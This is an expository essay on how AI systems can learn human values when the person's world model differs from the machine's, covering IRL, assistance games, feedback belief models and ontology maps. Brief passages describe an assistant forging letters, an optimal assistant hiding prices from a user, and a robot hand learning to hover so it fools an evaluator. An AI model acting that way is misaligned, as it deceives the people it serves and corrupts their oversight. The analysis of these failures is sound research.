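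In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to other counterexamples from Anna Mahtani by dividing the process into two stages. The agent first revises the set of possibilities she is aware of, then extends her probabilities to it. Rules such as reverse Bayesianism belong to the second stage, and Roussos argues that they can't be stated properly until there is a theory of the first. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent who is even slightly unsure of her original probabilities may seem to break reverse Bayesianism, because becoming aware of something new can lead her to drop them.

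These proposals concern beliefs, but new concepts also raise a question about values. Ana gave her friend's being unhappy a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of −5.33. Suppose she learns the concept of depression and divides unhappiness into depression, with probability 0.2, and ordinary sadness, with probability 0.4 and desirability −4. For unhappiness as a whole to stay at −5.33, depression must have a desirability of −8. But on reflection Ana may judge that depression is much worse, say −14, and unhappiness as a whole then falls to −7.33. Both results satisfy the averaging rule, so the rule doesn't determine whether she should revise her old judgment of unhappiness or her new judgment of depression.

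### Coherent values and what they refer to

Ana can therefore have coherent values defined entirely in her own terms, and decision theory doesn't require her to restate them in terms of physics. But coherence only relates her propositions to one another. Mongin and Baccelli mention that an algebra of the kind Bolker's theorem needs is essentially unique, meaning that any two have the same structure, whatever their propositions are about. So a helper whose algebra is also of this kind can't identify the proposition about Ana's friend just by comparing the two algebras' structures.

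Probabilities and desirabilities give the helper more information, but they don't establish that a concept refers to anything. The widow could give "the ghost is content" the same probability and desirability that Ana gives to "my friend is happy", and match her on every related proposition. Both women would satisfy all of Jeffrey's axioms, though only Ana cares about someone who exists.

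## Do methods that learn values assume a shared model of the world?

Coherence alone doesn't tell a helper what Ana's propositions are about, but the helper can also watch what she does. The two main methods in AI for learning what people want from their behavior are inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games. In their original forms, both make the shared-state assumption that the person and the machine describe the world with the same set of states. The pointers problem doesn't arise under this assumption, because any value defined on the person's states is already defined on the machine's.

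### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and a machine learns the behavior that earns the most reward. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less.

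Writing $R$ by hand is hard. In the driving example from The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a programmer would have to list every behavior that matters and decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) instead starts from an agent's behavior, assumes that the behavior is optimal, and works out which reward functions the agent could be maximizing.

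Suppose the agent chooses the same action, $a_1$, in every state. Let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$, with a row and a column for each state, and let $R$ be a list of rewards, one for each state. Ng and Russell proved that always choosing $a_1$ is optimal if and only if

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

for every other action $a$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and the symbol $\succeq$ means that every entry on the left is at least zero. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ lists the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps choosing $a_1$. So the condition requires that switching to another action for one step never leads, on average, to a better position.

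Many reward functions make the observed behavior optimal, including one that gives every state a reward of zero, which makes all behavior optimal. Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward function that makes the chosen action much better than the next best one and whose rewards are small and mostly zero.

The method assumes, through $P$ and $R$, that the agent plans with the same states and transition probabilities that the machine uses to interpret the plan. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the method as dropping the assumption that the true reward is known; the rest of the decision process is unchanged.

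When there are too many states to list, the machine can instead learn a weighted sum of features such as a car's average speed. A programmer usually chooses these features in advance, so the machine learns how much a driver cares about each one but can't discover anything else the driver cares about. Arora and Doshi (2018) note in a survey of the field that a machine that shares the person's environment and goals can reuse a learned reward function unchanged.

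### Assistance games

A machine that simply adopted a person's reward function would want coffee for itself every morning. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by treating the person and the robot as partners in a game, which researchers now often call an assistance game. At the start, the person learns a parameter $\theta$ that describes their preferences, and the robot doesn't. At each step $t$, both observe the state $s_t$ and choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$. Both then receive the same reward,

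$$R(s_t, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

The robot does well only if the person does, so it has a reason to learn $\theta$, and the person has a reason to teach it.

One of their examples involves paperclips, worth $\theta$ each, and staples, worth $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.52$. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips and assumes the choice was optimal learns only that $\theta$ is at least 0.5. If it began by treating all values of $\theta$ as equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that $\theta$ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.04 in the first round but gains 3.2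 in the second.

This improves on inverse reinforcement learning, which doesn't allow for teaching. But the person and the robot still describe the world in terms of the same paperclips and staples, so the robot only has to learn how to weigh one against the other. Rachel Freedman has pointed out that the game treats "make paperclips" as a single action, when it could as easily have used "bend this piece of wire" or "construct and operate a paperclip factory". People find "make paperclips", the level between those two, natural, but Freedman regards choosing the right level in general as an unsolved problem.

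The assumption is also hard to remove because the mathematics depends on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best joint strategy reduces to a planning problem for one agent, with one hidden state for each combination of $s$ and $\theta$. The reduction works because $\theta$ is the only private information in the game. Cooperative games in which each player sees different things are far harder to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation exponentially by using the fact that the person is "a full information agent". Its method also handles people who aren't perfectly rational, but it still needs the person to see the whole state, so Ana would have to know whether her friend is happy.

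### When the states don't match

Suppose an assistant describes the world only in terms of letters. It sees Ana send the parcel from the first example, which raises the chance of a cheerful letter from 0.75 to 0.80. A reward for cheerful letters explains her choice. If the assistant adopted this explanation, it would offer to forge the letters, since that raises the chance to 1.

The assistant has a different problem if Ana could have forged a letter but sent the parcel anyway. Let $d$ be the reward for a cheerful letter minus the reward for a gloomy one, ignoring the cost of each option. Ana preferred the parcel to doing nothing, so $0.80d \ge 0.75d$ and $d$ can't be negative. She also preferred it to forgery, so $0.80d \ge d$ and $d$ can't be positive. Therefore $d = 0$, and the assistant must conclude either that Ana cares about nothing in its world or that she made a mistake.

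Adding states to a robot's model doesn't always help. Suppose the widow who believes in her husband's ghost leaves a cup of tea out for him every night. The robot's model of the house may have a state for every cup but none for a ghost. A reward for tea on the table at midnight would fit her behavior, so the robot might set out 10 cups to please her.

A richer model can also contain too many candidates for what a person values. Suppose Ana's parcels improve both her friend's mood this week and her friend's satisfaction with life. An assistant that tracks both could explain the parcels with a reward for either. Her past choices would not help the assistant judge a drug that improved one and damaged the other.

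### What behavior leaves open

Even when the states match, behavior reflects what people believe as well as what they value. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. Suppose that an observer initially gives a probability of 0.1 to Ben wanting anchovies and 0.9 to his wanting tuna. If Ben picks up the wrong can one time in 20, the probability that he wants anchovies rises to

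$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.68.$$

An observer who assumed that Ben never makes mistakes would be certain. An observer who already had good evidence that he hates anchovies, and so started at 0.01, would reach only 0.16.

Behavior also gives no evidence about how a person values things they can't affect. If Ana can't affect a stranger, and her concern for the stranger is added to her other concerns, she would make the same choices even if she wished the stranger ill. This hardly matters while her helper can only post letters, but a powerful AI might be able to affect the stranger. De Font-Reaulx argues that, in general, the more outcomes an AI can influence, the more values it has to predict without having seen anyone act on them.

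De Font-Reaulx thinks that machines can often make these predictions, because many values derive from others. Nobody needs to watch Emmanuel Macron's cousin run from a scorpion to know that the cousin would rather not have one in the bedroom. It follows from a wish to stay healthy and some beliefs about scorpions. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

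where $r(o)$ is how much the person values $o$ for its own sake, and the impact on each further outcome $x_i$ is the expected value of how $x_i$ turns out if $o$ happens, minus the same figure if $o$ doesn't happen. All the probabilities come from the person's own world model.

In the main example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Suppose she values having the flu at −50 and not having it at 0, and thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 0.10 to 0.04. If she has no interest in the vaccine for its own sake, its value to her is $-50 \times 0.04 + 50 \times 0.10 = 3$. Inverse reinforcement learning might instead assign a reward of 3 to being vaccinated. That reward would also explain her visit to the clinic, but a machine using it would keep recommending the vaccine even if Miriam turned out to be immune. The machine also couldn't infer from it that she would like other protection from the flu.

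This should make value learning considerably easier. A machine that knows what Ana wants for her friend can infer her views on thousands of routine practical matters. But the method can't derive the basic values from which the others follow. If Ana cares about strangers for their own sake, a machine can't infer that from what she wants for her friend. It would have to ask her or guess from what other people are like. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what to do when a derived value rests on a false belief, such as when someone smokes only because they think it is harmless.

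### Why simplicity doesn't help

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that the usual rule of preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to infer an irrational person's preferences from their behavior. They split an explanation of someone's behavior into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behavior. The planner therefore includes the person's beliefs, biases and lapses. An explanation fits if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is what the person does in every situation.

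| Explanation of Ana's behavior | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Her friend's happiness, among other things | Fairly well, with some mistakes |
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what she does | Always picks the best option |
| Perfectly irrational | To avoid doing exactly what she does | Always picks the worst option |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Does the same things whatever she wants |

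All four explanations fit everything Ana does. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a few lines to a program for $\pi$ turns it into any of the last three explanations. Any explanation that fits can be run to produce $\pi$, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation that fits can be. The ordinary one is probably more complex, because it has to describe Ana's values and her mistakes separately.

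The proof allows a fixed number of extra lines, which depends on the programming language, and in practice those lines could change which explanation is shortest. A more important limit is that the theorem covers only simplicity. Observers can add assumptions, for example that people seldom choose the worst option or that regret is a sign of a mistake. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and mostly agree on the results, as the food-truck experiment suggests. But a machine can't derive the assumptions from behavior, so someone has to supply them. This problem would remain even if Ana and her helper had identical world models.

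### Allowing people to be wrong

Researchers have relaxed the original assumptions in stages. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman wrote programs that infer the preferences of people who may have false beliefs or give in to temptation. If someone walks to a noodle bar that turns out to be closed, the program can infer that they like noodles and didn't know the bar was closed. Like the food-truck program, it infers beliefs and desires together. But a false belief here is a wrong probability for a state that is also in the program's model, such as "the noodle bar is open".

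People can also be wrong about how the world works. In 2018 Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine studied people playing a game in which they land a spacecraft. A player who misjudges the engines may crash, and a program that assumes the player understands the game might infer that they wanted to crash. Reddy and colleagues instead modeled the player as planning with transition probabilities, $\hat{T}$, that could differ from the true ones, $T$. The program first estimated $\hat{T}$ from tasks with known goals. It then used $\hat{T}$ to infer what a player expected a move to do, and substituted a move that would have that effect. In a study with 12 participants, this method modeled people's intentions more accurately.

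Such corrections matter because the standard methods may infer the wrong reward if they use the wrong transition probabilities, though they can tolerate some other errors, such as a wrong guess about how random someone's choices are. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed this in work discussed in AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023). However, Reddy's solution needs tasks with known goals, and nobody can set Ana a task in which her deepest values are known beforehand. $\hat{T}$ also still describes movement between the program's own states, so no $\hat{T}$ could directly express a player's belief that a guardian spirit steadied the ship.

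In 2024 Scott Emmons and colleagues dropped the assumption that the person sees everything. In their partly observed assistance games, the person and the assistant can each see things the other can't. This is much closer to Ana's situation. Uncomfortably, the best possible assistant in these games sometimes hides information.

One reason for an assistant to interfere with a person's observations is to learn what the person wants. Suppose Ana is choosing between a parcel of books and a parcel of food for a friend, and today the food is so cheap that she would buy it whatever her friend preferred. If the assistant hides the prices, it can learn from her choice which parcel she thinks her friend would like, and choose better parcels for years. Asking Ana would be better than tricking her, and Emmons and colleagues proved that this reason to interfere disappears if the person can tell the assistant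 their preferences or plays optimally. They also proved that an optimal assistant may still have to interfere with observations when the person plays optimally, because it can communicate something it knows by choosing to interfere.

People's beliefs about the machine can distort their feedback too. Someone comparing routes for a delivery robot might prefer a short path along a cliff because they assume the trained robot will follow it perfectly. That preference would be sensible if they were right, but a clumsy robot trained on it could fall off the cliff.

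These repairs let the person have wrong probabilities, wrong physics or a poor view, but they still express the person's beliefs as probabilities over the machine's states. The 2024 work by Lang and colleagues on deceptive feedback does the same. Ana doesn't think in complete states of the world, so her mistakes may not have this form.

### Scoring what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré replace complete states with features, which are high-level properties that a person might care about. They propose attributing feedback to what the evaluator thinks happened. If researchers know that an evaluator approved of a robot hand because they believed it had grasped the ball, they know the evaluator values grasping, regardless of what the hand actually did.

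Let $\xi$ be one complete course of events, such as everything the hand does in one attempt. The person has a set of features $\Omega$, and a function $\lambda$ gives the strength with which each feature is really present in $\xi$. Lang and Forré call this function the person's ontology. The person also has a value for each feature, $R_\Omega$, and the true value of the attempt is a weighted sum:

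$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \lambda(\xi)_\omega \, R_\Omega(\omega).$$

The evaluator can't calculate this. They receive only an observation $o$, such as a video, and form a belief $\epsilon(o)$ about how strongly each feature is present. Their score is

$$G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \epsilon(o)_\omega \, R_\Omega(\omega).$$

Both equations have the same values and differ only in their strengths. The strengths can differ even if everything is visible. For example, someone can read every line of a long mathematical proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct.

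A human belief model consists of $\Omega$, $\lambda$, $\epsilon$ and a set $V$ of values that the researchers consider possible. $V$ can reflect prior knowledge, for example that the evaluator doesn't care whether the hand approaches from the left or the right. The researchers know the whole model and all the scores, and want to find $G$.

### The robot hand

Suppose there are two features, grasping the ball and merely hovering in front of it. In one attempt, the hand hovers. The camera is directly in front, so the evaluator believes the hand has grasped the ball and gives it 5 points. In the order (grasp, hover), the real strengths are $(0, 1)$, but the evaluator believes they are $(1, 0)$.

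Standard RLHF gives the 5 points to what the hand did, so it rewards hovering. The belief model gives them to grasping:

$$5 = 1 \times R_\Omega(\text{grasp}) + 0 \times R_\Omega(\text{hover}).$$

So grasping is worth 5, but the value of hovering is still unknown. It could be 0, −3 or even 8, because the evaluator hasn't yet scored anything they believed to be hovering. A cautious training process could aim for a real grasp, since its value is known. One that guessed optimistically about unknown values could still learn to hover.

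More feedback can settle the question, as long as the evaluator's beliefs vary. The table adds two invented observations.

| What the evaluator sees | Believed strengths (grasp, hover) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Front view | (1, 0) | 5 |
| Side view that shows a gap | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Blurred view | (0.6, 0.4) | 3 |

The side view shows what hovering is worth directly, because the evaluator sees a hovering hand and gives it 0. The blurred view would also be enough on its own, because if $3 = 0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times R_\Omega(\text{hover})$, then hovering is worth 0. The evaluator never has to recognize a hovering hand. A hundred more front views would not help determine this value.

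### The ambiguity that feedback leaves

Lang and Forré work out exactly what remains unknown in general. Suppose two sets of feature values produce the same scores, and let $D$ be the difference between them. Then $D$ adds nothing to the score of any observation, but it may change the true value of some courses of events. The remaining ambiguity is therefore the set of functions

$$\xi \mapsto \sum_{\omega} \lambda(\xi)_\omega D(\omega)$$

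for every difference $D$ in $V$ that contributes zero to every score. (Lang and Forré take $V$ to be a vector space, so the difference between two members of $V$ is also in $V$.) With only the front view, $D$ can be any multiple of $(0, 1)$, which is why the value of hovering is free.

They call a belief model complete when the only such function is zero everywhere. This happens, for example, whenever the real strengths for every possible course of events are a weighted sum of strengths that the evaluator believes in after some observation. For the hovering hand,

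$$(0, 1) = 2.5 \times (0.6, 0.4) - 1.5 \times (1, 0),$$

and applying the same weights to the scores gives $2.5 \times 3 - 1.5 \times 5 = 0$.

Completeness assumes exact scores, which people don't give. If the evaluator gave the blurred view 3.2 instead of 3, the inferred value of hovering would rise to 0.5. With a slightly less blurred view, and beliefs of $(0.9, 0.1)$, the same error of 0.2 would change the inferred value by 2 points. A complete model can therefore be useless in practice if the evaluator nearly always believes the same thing. People also usually compare two attempts instead of scoring each one, a case that Lang and Forré treat separately under extra conditions.

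### Covering concepts nobody can list

The method so far requires researchers to know the evaluator's features and beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic, so they ask when a different model would work. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the other allows. If a model covers the evaluator's real belief model and is complete, researchers can use it to infer $G$ correctly. Since the substitute covers the real model, it can represent the true $G$ together with the actual scores, and since it is complete, only one $G$ fits those scores.

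Covering amounts to being able to translate from the substitute's features to the person's. Let $\hat\lambda$ and $\hat\epsilon$ be the real and believed strengths in the substitute. It covers the real model if there is a linear translation $\Phi$, one that uses only weighted sums, such that

$$\lambda(\xi) = \Phi\,\hat\lambda(\xi) \quad \text{and} \quad \epsilon(o) = \Phi\,\hat\epsilon(o),$$

provided that the substitute also allows the corresponding values. The translation has to work for what the person believes as well as for what happened.

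A machine might distinguish between grasps from above and grasps from the side, while the evaluator has a single concept of grasping. The translation adds the machine's two strengths, so the machine's model covers the evaluator's. But the front view now shows only that some average of the two kinds of grasp is worth 5, so one could be worth 10 and the other 0. If the machine knows that the evaluator treats both alike, $V$ can require them to have equal values, which makes each worth 5. Lang and Forré work through a similar case, in which the person ignores a symmetry in the environment.

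Giving the machine more features makes them more likely to cover the person's concepts, but it also increases the ambiguity, so the machine needs more varied feedback or more prior knowledge.

Linearity also restricts which values the machine can represent. Suppose the machine has one feature for pressure on the left finger and one for pressure on the right, and the evaluator's "grasped" means that both fingers press. If pressure on either finger alone has no value, both weights must be zero, so pressure on both fingers has no value either. The machine would need another feature for both fingers pressing at once.

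### Borrowing features from a foundation model

To get a large enough set of features, Lang and Forré propose using foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as language models). In outline, one model's internal activity would represent what really happened. A version adapted to imitate the evaluator would represent what the evaluator believes after seeing the observation. Researchers would use these imitated beliefs to fit a linear scoring rule to the evaluator's feedback, then apply that rule to the representation of what really happened.

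The main reason for optimism is sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The translation is roughly linear, as covering requires. This is suggestive evidence that large models contain many human concepts in a convenient form. But researchers usually judge the features by whether they make sense to people looking at examples, which is a weaker test than whether they match everything one evaluator believes.

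The proposal is promising, but it depends on three conditions all holding. A given pattern of activity must mean the same thing in both versions of the model, or the scoring rule won't transfer. The imitation must also make the evaluator's mistakes. If it represents the hand as hovering when the evaluator misses this, it will credit the 5 points to hovering, which is the original error. Finally, the representation of what really happened must be accurate, so the method partly assumes that researchers can already extract a model's knowledge.

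Completeness may be the hardest condition to meet. If an AI can cause harm in a way that no evaluator would suspect, no evaluator's belief will include that feature, and more scores of the same kind won't reveal its value. Researchers could describe the possibility to evaluators and ask what they think of it, but only if they can explain it in terms the evaluators understand. Lang and Forré's work, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, is theoretical, and they present the foundation-model proposal as a starting point for experiments.

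This framework goes further than the earlier repairs because it doesn't require the person to think in the machine's states. But it still needs $\lambda$, which gives every feature a definite strength in every course of events. That is reasonable for a hand and a ball. For Ana, $\lambda$ would have to include the true strength of her friend's happiness in events that the machine describes in terms of sleep, hormones and choice of words. For the widow, $\lambda$ would have to assign a number to how content the ghost is.

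## How can a value defined in one model be evaluated in another?

A function that reads a friend's happiness off a machine's description of sleep, hormones and choice of words is a translation map, which takes the states of one world model to the states of another. Once a helper has such a map, using it is simple. Let $U$ be Ana's utility function on the states of her own model, and let $\phi$ take each of the helper's states to one of hers. The helper translates a state into Ana's terms and then applies $U$, a combination that mathematicians write as $U \circ \phi$. If $\phi$ gives probabilities instead of a single answer, the value of the helper's state $s$ is the average

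$$(U \circ \phi)(s) = \sum_{s_0} \phi(s_0 \mid s)\, U(s_0),$$

where $s_0$ runs over the states of Ana's model.

Suppose the helper's model distinguishes three conditions: the friend sleeps well and sees people, sleeps well but is alone, or sleeps badly. The map gives these conditions probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 of counting as "happy" in Ana's model, and her utility is 1 for happy and 0 for unhappy. If the helper thinks the three conditions have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the expected utility is 0.63. Introducing the friend to a neighbor might move 0.1 of probability from the second condition to the first, raising expected utility to 0.66. Treating the insomnia might move 0.1 from the third to the second, raising it to 0.67. The helper can therefore compare plans that Ana's model cannot describe.

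The map $\phi$ takes each state in the helper's model to a state in Ana's, so every state in the helper's model gets the value of the corresponding state in Ana's, even if thousands of the helper's states correspond to the same one. Finding $\phi$ is the hard part.

### De Blanc's two-way map

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) proposed a way to compute such a map. He considered a single agent whose model changes, like the diamond-making machine that discovers nuclear physics, and called the resulting loss of its goal an ontological crisis. An agent that valued only its own observations would never have such a crisis, but de Blanc rejected that solution because the agent might wirehead itself.

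His method works on models with finitely many hidden states. A table $T^x$ holds the transition probabilities for action $x$, and a table $A$ holds the probability of each observation in each state. The old model (subscript 0) and the new one (subscript 1) have the same actions and observations.

De Blanc wanted the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, the map should pair their states one to one, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should nearly do so. He therefore looks for two maps at once, $\phi$ from new to old and $\psi$ from old to new, that let each model simulate the other. To predict the effect of action $x$ in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, apply $T_0^x$ there, and translate the result back. The best pair of maps minimizes

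$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi).$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the tables' columns. It is zero when two tables agree and grows as the second table gives too little probability to outcomes likely under the first. The terms in the sum over $x$ compare transitions, and the other two compare observations.

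### Four cells that turn out to be five

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. Intuitively, it should head for the right end of the longer corridor.

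De Blanc's program started from random maps and made small changes until none improved the score. Different starting points led to different final maps. The table shows the best result from 10 runs. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, which is to stand in the old model's third cell.

| New cell | Old cell it translates to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
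|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The map preserves the original goal. How the other goal should translate is less clear, because "third from the left" and "next to the right end" describe the same cell of the old corridor. The old utility function assigns that cell one number and doesn't record which description mattered to the designer. The map translates the goal as standing next to the right end, and gives half credit for standing third from the left in the new corridor.

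The probability 0.496 measures how poorly the middle cell fits the old model, not doubt about the agent's location, since an agent in that cell may know exactly where it is. $U \circ \phi$ nevertheless treats the poor fit as if it were a lottery.

Translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it only if the state is one of the two ends, although De Blanc describes this as true in general. The cells next to the ends come back as themselves with probability 0.715, and the middle cell with probability 0.276. The middle cell is more likely to come back as each of its two neighbors than as itself.

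He calls the method ad hoc and leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different sizes, or an agent whose sensors are replaced. The method is also intractable for large models. The corridor map has only 20 entries, but a model with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states. A map between two such models would have about $10^{18}$ entries.

### Good predictions, wrong values

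De Blanc's score measures how well each model predicts the other, and it doesn't depend on $U$. Suppose Ana owns a sealed box that contains either her grandmother's ring or a perfect copy, and neither she nor her helper can ever find out which. Her model and the helper's have the same two states, "ring" and "copy". The map that pairs ring with ring and the map that pairs ring with copy both get a perfect score, but a helper that used the second would value the copy. De Blanc requires that names be irrelevant, so the helper can't choose between the maps by matching the states' names. In a richer model, the box's history might distinguish them, but only if it leaves some trace in the model's structure.

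Computer scientists call systems that can simulate each other bisimilar, and the usual definition in reinforcement learning also takes value into account. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains that two states are bisimilar when every action gives the same immediate reward in both and leads to equivalent states with the same probabilities. De Blanc could not simply add the equal-reward condition, because the new model's states have no rewards until the map supplies them.

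A model built around one reward can also be hard to reuse for another. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) describes a system that keeps only the information relevant to a single reward function. This helps it ignore distractions, but it has to relearn its representation when the reward changes, because it may have discarded something the new goal needs. Similarly, a helper that had built its model around cheerful letters might not have kept the information it needs to work out whether a friend is happy.

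### Maps between causal models

De Blanc's two models share the same actions, but a helper may have options that Ana's model lacks. Researchers who study causal abstraction, the relation between a detailed causal model and a coarser one, therefore translate interventions as well as states. In the definition that Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, use, a state map $\tau$ and an intervention map $\omega$ must satisfy

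$$\tau\big(P_{\text{detailed}}(\,\cdot \mid do(i))\big) = P_{\text{coarse}}(\,\cdot \mid do(\omega(i)))$$

for every intervention $i$ on the detailed model. Intervening and then translating the result has to give the same probabilities as translating the intervention and then performing it.

Even a map that meets this condition exactly can turn the best action into a bad one. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) proves this with two counterexamples. In one, a symmetric mechanism connects a treatment and an outcome that each have two possible values. Swapping both pairs of labels leaves every prediction correct but reverses which treatment is best, much as with the ring.

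The other counterexample keeps the outcomes in the right order but changes the gaps between them. Suppose the detailed model has three outcomes worth 0, 0.6 and 1, and the coarse model gives the corresponding outcomes values of 0, 0.4 and 1. One action always produces the middle outcome, and another produces the best or the worst with equal probability. The first action has the higher expected value in the detailed model (0.6 against 0.5) but the lower one in the coarse model (0.4 against 0.5). Using $U \circ \phi$ avoids this failure because it carries the original values over instead of assigning them separately in each model, but it doesn't prevent the swapped labels.

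Zennaro and colleagues therefore measure two errors separately: how far the map is from meeting the condition above, and how much it distorts rewards. The expected rewards of an action and its translation differ by at most the sum of these errors. A follow-up, *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), shows that when both errors are small, a coarse model that takes little compute can safely rule out many options. In its simulated epidemic, a planner must choose one community to lock down. Trying out lockdowns of large merged communities in a coarse simulator first, and then searching only the promising ones in detail, led to better choices than searching everything in detail. In both papers, however, the map between the models is given in advance.

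Sometimes no exact map exists. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) give the example of total cholesterol. It is the sum of LDL, which raises the rate of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it, so raising total cholesterol has no definite effect on heart disease. They treat a coarse value as a probability distribution over the detailed values it could stand for. In their main example, two insurers sell two kinds of cheap plan, one that pays 90 percent of claims and one that pays 10 percent. The first insurer mostly sells the 90 percent plan and the second mostly sells the 10 percent plan, so a claim on a "cheap plan" succeeds with probability 0.74 at the first and 0.26 at the second. If Ana's concept of happiness lumps together conditions that have different effects, a helper could likewise treat it as a distribution over those conditions,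 but the right distribution would depend on the circumstances.

A map can also fit too easily. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied maps from the internal activity of neural networks to simple algorithms that might describe what the networks do. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random, untrained weights to an algorithm for a language task. A flexible enough map can do the computation itself, so a researcher who found a perfect map from a helper's network to Ana's concept of happiness would still not know whether the network represents happiness. Restricting the map, for example to linear functions, avoids this problem, but the map will then miss concepts that the network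 encodes in other ways.

A good test should therefore reject bad maps as well as accept good ones. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built maps by hand for ten systems with agreed explanations, then deliberately broke either the system or the explanation and checked which of more than thirty validity measures detected the change. Measures that compare only what the two models predict under normal conditions were unreliable, because different mechanisms can produce the same observations. The reliable measures were based on interventions on the system, including on variables that the explanation leaves out. For example, if a map calculates happiness from sleep and hormones alone, a tester should also change the friend's bank balance in the helper's model and check that the translated happiness still behaves as Ana's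 model predicts. Encouragingly, the researchers' own measure could give a stable answer after as few as 30 interventions. But they tested it on systems for which they knew the right answer, which nobody has for happiness.

In most research on neural networks, an expert proposes the coarse model. Other methods learn the map from data about both models. Saulus and colleagues learn the coarse model from detailed data alone. They assume that many detailed variables affect one another only through a few hidden factors, and that each factor has some detailed variables tied to it alone. Their method needs no expert, but the factors it finds summarize the detailed system and may not include Ana's concepts. The next section covers the conditions under which they would.

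### Kosoy's fixed ontology

In Vanessa Kosoy's formalism, an agent has one permanent and rather vague model of the world, called the ontological model, and its reward function $r$ applies to the states of that model. The agent's hypotheses about how the world really works can be far more detailed, but each must include a map $\iota$ from its own states to those of the ontological model, so nobody has to search for a map after the agent's beliefs change. The reward for a detailed state $s$ is $r(\iota(s))$, which has the same form as $U \circ \phi$.

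The map $\iota$ has to preserve structure. If an action in state $s$ leads to certain next states and observations, their probabilities after translation must be among those the ontological model allows for that action in $\iota(s)$.

The corridor shows why the ontological model has to be vague. Suppose it were the exact four-cell corridor. The left end in the five-cell hypothesis must translate to the four-cell corridor's left end, because they look the same. The cells one, two and three steps to the right must then translate to old cell 2, old cell 3 and the old right end. But an agent three steps from the left end of the longer corridor sees that it has not reached the right end. So no structure-preserving map exists, and the agent could never believe in a fifth cell.

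Now suppose the ontological model has only two states, "at the right end" and "elsewhere", and allows a step right from "elsewhere" to reach the end with any probability. A corridor of four, five or a hundred cells fits this model, and the reward is always for standing in the last cell.

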